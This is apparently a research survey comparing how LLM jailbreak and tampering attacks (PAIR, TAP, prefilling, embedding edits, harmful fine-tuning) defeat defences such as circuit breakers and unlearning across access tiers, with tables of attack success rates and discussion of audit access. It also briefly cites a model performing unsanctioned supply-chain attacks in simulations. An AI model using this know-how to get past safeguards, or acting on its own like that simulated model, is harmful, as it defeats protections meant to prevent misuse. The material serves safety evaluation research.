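$$c_1 \max\left(0, \cos(r_{\text{harmful}}, r'_{\text{harmful}})\right) + c_2 \left\lVert r_{\text{ordinary}} - r'_{\text{ordinary}} \right\rVert$$

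The first term reaches zero once the activations on harmful text are at right angles to the original ones. The second keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were. The hope was that harmful answers depend on certain internal states whatever attack is used, so the defence would also work against attacks it wasn't trained on.

The table shows attack success rates for four of the six models. R2D2 is the Mistral model that Mazeika's team trained to resist GCG.

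| Attack | Access | Llama 3 8B | R2D2 | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Chat | 12.4% | 16.5% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| PAIR, prompts refined by a language model | Chat | 18.7% | 59.9% | 7.5% | 23.3% |
| TAP-T, prompts transferred from another model | Chat | 17.4% | 68.7% | 2.1% | 17.5% |
| Multilingual | Chat | 19.3% | 4.7% | 3.5% | 7.3% |
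| Prefilling | Prefilling | 84.9% | 46.9% | 3.3% | 4.9% |
| Input embeddings | Full weights | 80.4% | 46.3% | 9.6% | 15.7% |
| Edited activations | Full weights | 91.2% | 30.7% | 8.7% | 6.2% |

Across all six models, 13 of the 15 pairs rank in the same order under TAP-T and prefilling (tau = 0.73). One of the two reversals is not meaningful, because the two models' TAP-T rates were 17.4% and 17.5%. The other, between Llama 3 and R2D2, is large, though tau does not reflect its size. Llama 3 was about 51 points safer than R2D2 under TAP-T and 38 points less safe under prefilling.

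R2D2 already ranks ahead of Llama 3 in chat under the multilingual attack, so a fairer comparison uses each model's worst result at each tier. In these chat tests, the worst result was 19.3% for Llama 3 and 68.7% for R2D2. An attacker who can prefill can still use the chat attacks, so R2D2's worst result stays at 68.7%. Llama 3's rises to 84.9%, so the ranking still reverses, and shallow refusal training in Llama 3 is a likely reason.

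Circuit breakers looked strong at every tier in this table, but the embedding results did not last. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found it suspicious that any defence could resist an attacker who can set a model's input numbers freely. They made three changes to the attack and didn't tune it any further:

| Embedding attack | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
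|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Better optimiser and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 responses per request | 100% | 100% |

The last row counts a request as broken if any of the 20 responses succeeds, so part of the final jump comes from a larger attack budget. The grader doesn't seem to have inflated the result. When Schwinn and Geisler read samples of its decisions, they found one response wrongly counted as harmful, but other responses to the same request had broken the model anyway. The new attack also reached 100% against three models without circuit breakers. In the original test, Llama 3 with circuit breakers had appeared about eight times as resistant as ordinary Llama 3, but that kind of advantage disappeared against a better attack at the same tier.

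Schwinn and Geisler's result matters mainly for open-weight releases, and it doesn't overturn the prefilling figures, which they did not retest. But circuit breakers also looked weaker against prompts when tested with better attacks, including the one by Nasr and colleagues.

### Seventy-four models and eleven attacks

The largest controlled comparison is in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* by Che, Casper and colleagues (2025). They trained Llama 3 8B with eight unlearning methods to make it worse at biology questions from WMDP, and saved eight checkpoints for each method. A TAR model released by its developers brought the total to 65. To study refusals, they also used nine existing Llama 3 8B models, eight of them safety-trained and one trained to comply with every request.

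Five attacks changed only the input. Two of these were gradient searches, GCG and the older AutoPrompt, and the others were a search without gradients, prompts improved by a language model, and a prompt written by hand. Six tampering attacks changed the model:

- altering the input embeddings;
- altering activations deeper in the model;
- pruning, which deleted 15% of the weights;
- fine-tuning an adapter on unrelated, harmless text;
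- fine-tuning an adapter on relevant text;
- fine-tuning all the weights on relevant text.

The two groups don't match the access tiers exactly, because the gradient searches require access to the weights even though they change only the prompt. Each attack had to work across questions, so it couldn't succeed just by forcing one answer.

Che and colleagues scored each unlearning method by how much it lowered the WMDP score $S$ without lowering general ability $G$:

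$$\frac{(S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}) - (G_{\text{before}} - G_{\text{after}})}{S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{chance}}}$$

A perfect method scores 1. The table gives this score for the best version of each method, along with that version's WMDP score before attacks and under the most successful attack of each kind. Three of the methods are new here. GradDiff raises the model's error on the unwanted subject, ELM trains the model to imitate ignorance of it, and PB&J uses projections to remove related signals from the model's activations.

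| Method | Unlearning score | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| RMU with training against altered activations | 0.73 | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| GradDiff | 0.17 | 25% | 27% | 67% |
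| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The rankings in the last two columns show little agreement (tau is −0.18), mostly because of differences of a few points. Nine of the 28 pairs differ by at least five points in both columns, and seven of those nine keep their order. The two that reverse are RMU against circuit breakers and RMU against GradDiff. The GradDiff reversal is of little interest because its model could barely write fluently. Circuit breakers did six points better than RMU against input attacks and nine points worse against tampering.

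The study measured how much each of 11 attacks increased each model's score. Principal component analysis then tested how few dimensions could summarize those 11 increases. Three dimensions explained 89% of the variation across the 65 unlearned models and 96% across the nine refusal models. The attacks' effects therefore overlap a lot, but models can still change rank from one attack to another, which they could not do if a single quality called "robustness" determined all the increases. For the unlearned models, the first dimension mainly separated fine-tuning on relevant text from the other attacks.

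The correlations between attacks fit this pattern. Any two input attacks correlated at 0.78 to 0.97 across the 65 models, whereas tampering attacks correlated less strongly with one another and with the input attacks. The pattern would probably be weaker in other models, because all 65 descend from Llama 3 8B and up to eight came from the same training run. There were also only nine refusal models, and three components would explain most of the variation in almost any dataset that small.

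Altered embeddings, altered activations, pruning and harmless fine-tuning all correlated with the success of input attacks that the defences had not trained against. Fine-tuning on relevant text was more useful as a cautious upper estimate of that success, because the better of its two forms matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. Team members from the UK AI Security Institute also supplied a private attack that the rest of the team couldn't see. Fine-tuning on relevant text matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models, and only pruning and harmless fine-tuning still correlated clearly with its success.

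Che and colleagues then tried to predict each model's worst result under input attacks from its results under a few other attacks. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were input attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering attacks. Tampering attacks did not consistently help predict the average result. Apart from pruning and harmless fine-tuning, they were also weak predictors of performance on the institute's own biology test. So part of the ranking's apparent stability is specific to the questions used.

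Fine-tuning overcame refusals more effectively than the best input attack on all eight safety-trained models, but the full set of nine models was too small to show whether the two kinds of attack ranked them alike. Tampering results did correlate with those of Cascade, a commercial multi-turn attack. Fine-tuning did not generally exceed Cascade, so it isn't always a safe upper estimate of how well input attacks can do.

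Fine-tuning could remove more than 30 points of protection from every unlearning method that preserved the model's general abilities. Che and colleagues report that this took no more than 16 training steps and 128 examples, although their list of attacks also includes runs of up to 50 steps. A single step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology raised the WMDP score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR was the exception, since only one of nine fine-tuning attacks on it gained more than 10 points, but it had left the model barely fluent.

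### Leading models before and after fine-tuning

In early 2025, customers could fine-tune some leading hosted models, so researchers could compare more than small open ones. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) jailbreak-tuned GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model from DeepSeek. Before fine-tuning, all four refused nearly every plain request, and Gemini had the highest StrongREJECT score, at 6%. Afterwards, all four scored above 80%. Across more than 30 versions of the attack, the DeepSeek model answered every request at least seven times.

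The four models looked equally safe before any attack and equally unsafe after fine-tuning. They differed when FAR.AI tried 11 jailbreak prompts without fine-tuning. DeepSeek's R1 seemed somewhat weaker than the others overall, but the gaps between models varied a lot from one jailbreak to the next.

The scores after fine-tuning also can't support a ranking because the models were trained on different numbers of harmful examples, with 100 for GPT-4o and Claude, 1,500 for the DeepSeek model and 5,000 for Gemini. A higher score could also come from a less capable model. One version of the DeepSeek model scored over 93%, but it had stopped reasoning and its answers had become much poorer. The test also measured the models' refusals rather than the full protection a provider could offer. The researchers thought a simple output filter would have stopped their attacks on the hosted models.

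How much the differences between models shrink depends on how hard the tester attacks. The gap between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Flash in the later jailbreak-tuning paper came from tests in which only a small share of the training data was harmful. Training on only harmful data raised 1.5 Flash's score by about 50 points and 2.0 Flash's by only 10 to 20, which removed much of the gap. Small open-weight models also score similarly under full-strength attacks. The worst scores that Hossain and colleagues recorded for undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters all fell between 0.86 and 0.90.

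### How many reversals remain

A reversal between tiers is convincing if the models, requests and grader stayed the same, the gap between models was clear at both tiers, and the reversal holds for the most effective attack at each. Two reversals in these studies nearly meet these conditions. Llama 3 8B was safer than R2D2 in chat but less safe with prefilling, and unlearning with circuit breakers resisted input attacks better than RMU but resisted tampering less well.

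Neither case is secure. The first could turn into compression with a larger attack budget, since Struppek and colleagues broke almost every open-weight model they tested once they combined many kinds of prefilled openings. The second depends on gaps of six and nine points between single versions of each model.

*Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) shows that models with nearly equal refusal rates in chat can differ widely under prefilling. It tested three small models on the same 100 AdvBench requests with the same grader. All three refused more than 93% of the plain requests. With prefilling, trying three openings succeeded on 99% of requests for Qwen3 8B, 90% for Llama 3.1 8B and 22% for Gemma 7B. Gemma often began to comply and then broke off to refuse, while Qwen rarely did. Qwen had complied least often with plain requests, but the three models were too close on those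 requests for this to count as a clear reversal. The ranking under prefilling also depended on the opening. A standard opening succeeded more often against Llama than Qwen, 75% to 61%, while a slightly reformatted one succeeded more often against Qwen.

In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, data filtering defended better than circuit breakers against fine-tuning but worse against facts supplied in the prompt. This reversal can't be attributed to the access tier alone, because supplying the facts also changes what the model has to do.

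Researchers mostly haven't compared how the most capable models rank at different access tiers. In *aiXamine* (2026), four open-weight Qwen3.5 models scored between 98.7 and 99.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreak prompts, level with Claude 4.5 at 98.5 and ahead of GPT-5 at 90.2. Anyone can prefill or retrain the Qwen models, but outsiders can't do either to current Claude models. Neither *aiXamine* nor the leaderboard by Timm and colleagues tested whether its ranking holds after prefilling or fine-tuning.

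## What a test at one tier shows about another

What a test at one access tier shows about another depends on what the attack required, which safeguards were running and how hard the testers tried. This matters to a developer deciding whether to publish the weights of a model tested mostly in chat. It also matters to a company choosing a chat service after reading that researchers used fine-tuning to remove the underlying model's refusals.

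### What a success or a failure proves

A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness at the tier where the attack worked, and at any other tier where an attacker can do the same things against the same or fewer safeguards. For example, a prompt that gets past a model's refusals in chat will usually also work for someone who runs the same weights at home. But an attack that edits the weights provides no direct evidence about chat, where users can't edit them.

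Finding an attack can take more access than using it:

| Attack | Access needed to find it | Access needed to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by hand | Chat | Chat |
| Prompt from a score-guided search | Log-probabilities, from this model or a similar one | Chat |
| Prompt from a gradient search | Full weights, of this model or a similar one | Chat |
| Prefilled opening | Prefilling | Prefilling |
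| Harmful training examples | A fine-tuning API | A fine-tuning API |
| Edited activations | Full weights | Full weights |

A success counts at the tier in the last column, regardless of what access the tester had during the search. Testers who have the weights can therefore show that an attack works through chat, as long as they also try the finished prompt on the hosted service with its filters running.

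A failed attack proves much less. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with the failures:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If testers fail in all 300 attempts, they can say with 95% confidence that an attempt succeeds less than about 1% of the time. But a model with a true success rate of 0.1% would pass this test 74% of the time, and an attacker who made 10,000 attempts on it would almost certainly succeed at least once. The 1% limit also applies only to the kind of attempt the testers made, and a new technique would have its own success rate. The testers' best result is therefore a lower bound on what attackers can do, and that bound is zero if the testers never succeed.

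### When deeper access gives a cautious estimate

One way to make a failure more informative is to give testers more access than real attackers will have. If even these testers fail, a chat customer should fail too. To see when this holds, let $V$ be the most that anyone could get at a tier with the best possible attack, and $M$ what the testers actually got. Someone with the weights can do everything a chat customer can, so

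$$V_{\text{chat}} \le V_{\text{weights}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad M_{\text{weights}} \le V_{\text{weights}}$$

These inequalities don't determine whether $M_{\text{weights}}$ is above or below $V_{\text{chat}}$. The test gives a cautious estimate only if the testers' attack on the weights is at least as good as the best attack through chat.

A test with a small tampering budget can easily fail to meet that condition. The first embedding attack on circuit breakers succeeded far less often than people who could only type prompts. Testers with access to the weights can avoid the largest underestimates by also running the strongest known chat attacks and reporting the higher success rate.

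An attack may also damage the model, as some of the fine-tuning in *TamperBench* did. A less damaging jailbreak in chat might produce fewer but better answers.

The first inequality can also fail, because a hosted product may include tools and faults that the weights alone do not. A chat service might have web search, a place to run code or access to private databases. A tester who examines only the bare model would miss what such tools add. OpenAI gave gpt-oss a browser in its worst-case tests. Nobody could have found the software error in Anthropic's HackerOne programme by examining the weights, because the fault was in the product.

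When testers avoid these problems, a test with deeper access can give a good cautious estimate of what attackers with less access could do. Fine-tuning on relevant text did this for nearly all the unlearned models that Che and colleagues tested.

### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when an attack succeeds. They needed questions with answers they could check, so they used either the system prompt or fine-tuning to make Llama 3.1 models refuse harmless maths and biology questions. Then they used eight kinds of attack to get past those refusals.

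The experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku relied on the model's real safety training instead. The researchers reworded school maths problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, so that Claude refused most of them. The new wording might have made the problems harder, so they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions and used Claude's answers to those as the baseline.

They define the tax as the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

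$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy after the jailbreak}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

The accuracy after the jailbreak includes only the questions that the model answered, so failing often doesn't by itself give an attack a high tax. The tax reached 92% on maths questions. PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, was among the attacks that reduced accuracy most. Fine-tuning and many-shot prompts mostly preserved the Llama model's accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related attack got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%.

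The tax had no clear relation to how often an attack succeeded, and larger models didn't pay less. Two attacks with the same success rate can therefore be worth very different amounts to an attacker. Suppose a model normally solves 90% of a set of problems, and two attacks each get it to answer 95% of them:

| Attack | Problems answered | Tax | Problems answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompt in chat | 95% | 80% | 17% |
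| Fine-tuning | 95% | 5% | 81% |

A report that gave only the success rates would make chat access look as dangerous as fine-tuning. In the real experiments, though, the loss of accuracy depended more on the attack method than on the tier. Many-shot prompts, which consist only of text, reduced accuracy only a little, while the fine-tuning in the safety gap experiments made models noticeably worse at trivia. An attacker who can choose between methods will look for one that preserves accuracy, so developers can't rely on the loss of accuracy as a safeguard.

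The questions were harmless and the models are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to dangerous requests today. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers versions of their leading models without safeguards. Researchers could then measure the tax on harmful tasks with checkable answers, such as those in cybersecurity.

### The case for deeper access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors should have white-box access even to a system that the public will only use as a black box. It also calls for "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about the training data, the methods and the developer's own test results.

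Part of their case is that many black-box attacks are indirect versions of white-box ones. For example, gradient searches on open models produce some prompts that also work on other models. These prompts look like nonsense, and someone typing into a chat window would be very unlikely to think of them. Auditors limited to writing their own prompts would probably miss this kind of weakness, but an attacker could find such a prompt using another model and then use it on the hosted one.

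Casper and colleagues also recommend attacking a model's activations. Some failures that depend on a rare prompt are easier to find this way, because a single activation pattern may represent a whole concept. Resistance to internal attacks would then be good evidence of resistance to prompts, though most of the evidence for this at the time came from vision models. A successful internal attack is harder to interpret, because an edit can create an internal state that no prompt would produce.

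Reading activations can also support claims that no number of chat tests could establish. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. Through chat, the auditor can only collect examples and look for a pattern. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a classifier on them to predict whether the user is conservative or liberal. If that proves impossible, it is stronger evidence that the model can't adapt its answers this way. The same approach could test whether an unlearned model still has knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers, though a failed classifier doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent.

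Fine-tuning gives auditors another way to look for hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues consider it most relevant for models that might leak, that the developer plans to release, or that customers can fine-tune. They note that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks on language models, and they recommend testing through both chat and fine-tuning. They warn that a poor audit can be worse than none, because it may give the public unjustified confidence.

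### The case for realistic access

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for starting with black-box tests. It calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. Black-box access also carries less risk than deeper access. But the results cover only the version and the inputs that the auditor tried, and the paper leaves open when an audit needs deeper access.

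A stronger argument for realistic access is that a test without a provider's filters can greatly understate the protection of the hosted service. Anthropic's filters, for instance, cut the success rate of the HackerOne prompts from about 14% to 0.5%. The gap is even wider for a test that edits the weights, which no customer of a hosted model can do. Testers also have limited time, and working on such attacks leaves less of it for attacks that customers could make.

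One reply is that the model may not stay on the provider's servers. Take an invented case in which the hosted service answers 0.5% of attacks, someone with the weights can get an answer to every request, and there is a 1% chance that the weights leak. The average is

$$0.99 \times 0.5\% + 0.01 \times 100\% \approx 1.5\%$$

Two thirds of this comes from the possible leak. The calculation assumes the same number of attacks in both cases, but a thief who kept the weights private would probably carry out fewer. Still, a small chance of a leak can matter more than a small improvement to the filters.

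A refusal rate measured in chat shows little about how bad a leak of the model's weights would be. FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* illustrates this with two older models, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which both complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous requests. But o1 had more dangerous knowledge, so FAR.AI judged it safe for controlled use through an API only if its weights stayed secure, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet might have been safe even with broader access. FAR.AI presents this as a demonstration of the method, not a formal safety evaluation.

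Another reply is that testing with deeper access can expose a weakness before attackers find it through chat. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave the nonprofit several versions of one model, including one with full production safeguards, one with the biology filters off, and a "railfree" one with no biological safeguards. In one test of requests for help evading screening, the production versions refused every time, but an early version without the filters rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test even without filters.

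Testers with access only to the production versions would have recorded perfect refusals before and after the repair. The early result understated the protection of the hosted product, as critics of deeper access would expect. But it also showed that the filters provided nearly all of that protection, so an attacker who got past them would have met little further resistance.

Deeper access can lead to leaks, and Casper and colleagues propose several ways to limit that risk. A developer could let auditors run white-box tests through an interface that never gives them a copy of the weights. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites, with contractual penalties for disclosure. When their paper appeared in January 2024, outside audits of leading models had been black-box as far as the public knew. SecureBio's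 range of versions is a clear improvement on that, though turning off safeguards does not give auditors access to gradients or activations.

### What evaluators disclose

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's publicly available models through their developer APIs. VentureBeat reports that both companies relaxed their models' external safeguards and did not intend the tests as a like-for-like comparison. The models' settings also differed. OpenAI used Claude 4's reasoning by default, and Anthropic left out o3-pro because it didn't work with Anthropic's testing tools. According to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests*, the companies wanted to find the most concerning actions the models might attempt rather than recreate real use. The results are therefore evidence of how the models tend to behave, but a poor guide to which company's product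 is harder to misuse.

In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the models on a simulated company network with their cyber safeguards disabled, and it warns that the results don't reflect public deployment. AISI also turned off the model's cyber filters in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), because they are designed to block unsanctioned activity and would have hidden what the model attempts on its own. Neither test measured how well the safeguards stop misuse.

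SecureBio also published the dates of its testing. It received access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later, got updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. It had three working weeks in total, but only one with the versions closest to launch. These dates help readers judge how much weight to give a failure to find problems.

Developers' own statements need the same details. In its system card, Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. Readers need to know who looked, for how long and with what access to judge how reassuring that is. For the earlier Fable 5, Bansal, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, mentions an outside bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours that found no universal jailbreak. That figure is useful, but participants in an earlier Anthropic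 programme also found no universal jailbreak in a two-stage filter system, and other experts later broke it.

Test results also depend on the filter settings. Anthropic's filters for Fable deliberately block some harmless requests to leave what the company calls a safety margin, which is larger for Fable 5 than for its previous models. Fable 5.1's filters block fewer harmless requests by mistake than Fable 5's did at launch, so an attack success rate for one version may not hold for the other. Bansal also describes a twin model, Mythos 5, which gives vetted defenders the full capabilities that Fable 5's filters restrict, so a single result can't describe both products.

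For this reason, the research organisation GovAI recommends in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that developers report on safeguards for each major way they offer a model, rather than once per model. It adds that current evaluations mostly cover protections in the model and leave out parts of the wider system, such as access controls and monitoring after release.

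A list of what testers could do is clearer than a broad label such as "grey-box" or "white-box", because papers use these labels differently. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count some fine-tuning as grey-box.

### What official guidance asks for

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a five-step process for developers. They should:

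1. State what the safeguards must prevent, ideally naming the attackers they have in mind and any assumptions.
2. List the safeguards they plan to use.
3. Collect evidence that the safeguards work, with help from third parties.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks can weaken a safeguard that once worked.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

The first step would prevent many mistaken inferences between tiers, because a developer making a claim about customers in chat would have to specify that group. The evidence can come from testing all the safeguards together or one at a time. The principles don't cover security against theft of the weights, so a developer could follow every step and still know little about what a thief could do.

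Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) generally include a model's most advanced versions with few or no safeguards when they assess its risks. Evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the relevant attackers, and must test it with the kinds of tools it will have in use. The Code therefore lets testers go beyond what realistic attackers could do.

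The Code also requires companies to test their safeguards against attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaking. The more a company relies on its safeguards, the more thorough these tests must be. A company that considers its model dangerous but well protected needs stronger evidence about its filters than one whose model lacks dangerous knowledge.

The Code says evaluators should have "adequate" access. Where appropriate, this includes activations, gradients, raw token scores, the model's reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, which leaves much to judgement. The same access terms apply to independent outside evaluators. Companies must use these evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Companies may not store or analyse the evaluators'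 test inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder to tune a model to a particular test.

The public may see much less of this information than regulators do. The Code requires companies to publish summaries only where they are necessary to assess or reduce risk, and companies can remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. But a company could state the access tier, the filters in use and the hours of testing without revealing how any attack works.

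### Two conclusions from the same test

Suppose that ten testers spend 400 hours in November attacking a hosted model through its chat window, with the provider's filters running and account bans switched off. None of them finds a method that gets detailed answers to more than two of ten questions about biological weapons. The provider could draw a conclusion that is much too broad:

> Our model is safe from biological misuse.

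This treats a failure by ten people as proof that nobody can succeed, and extends it to tiers that they never tried. A properly limited conclusion would be longer:

> In November, ten testers spent 400 hours attacking our chat service with its filters on. No method they found got detailed answers to more than two of our ten questions. The result applies to this version of the model and to the filter settings we used that month. Account bans were off, so customers may face more protection than the testers did. We did not test prefilling, fine-tuning or the model without its filters, and the result does not show what someone with the weights could do. A more skilled or patient attacker might still succeed through chat.
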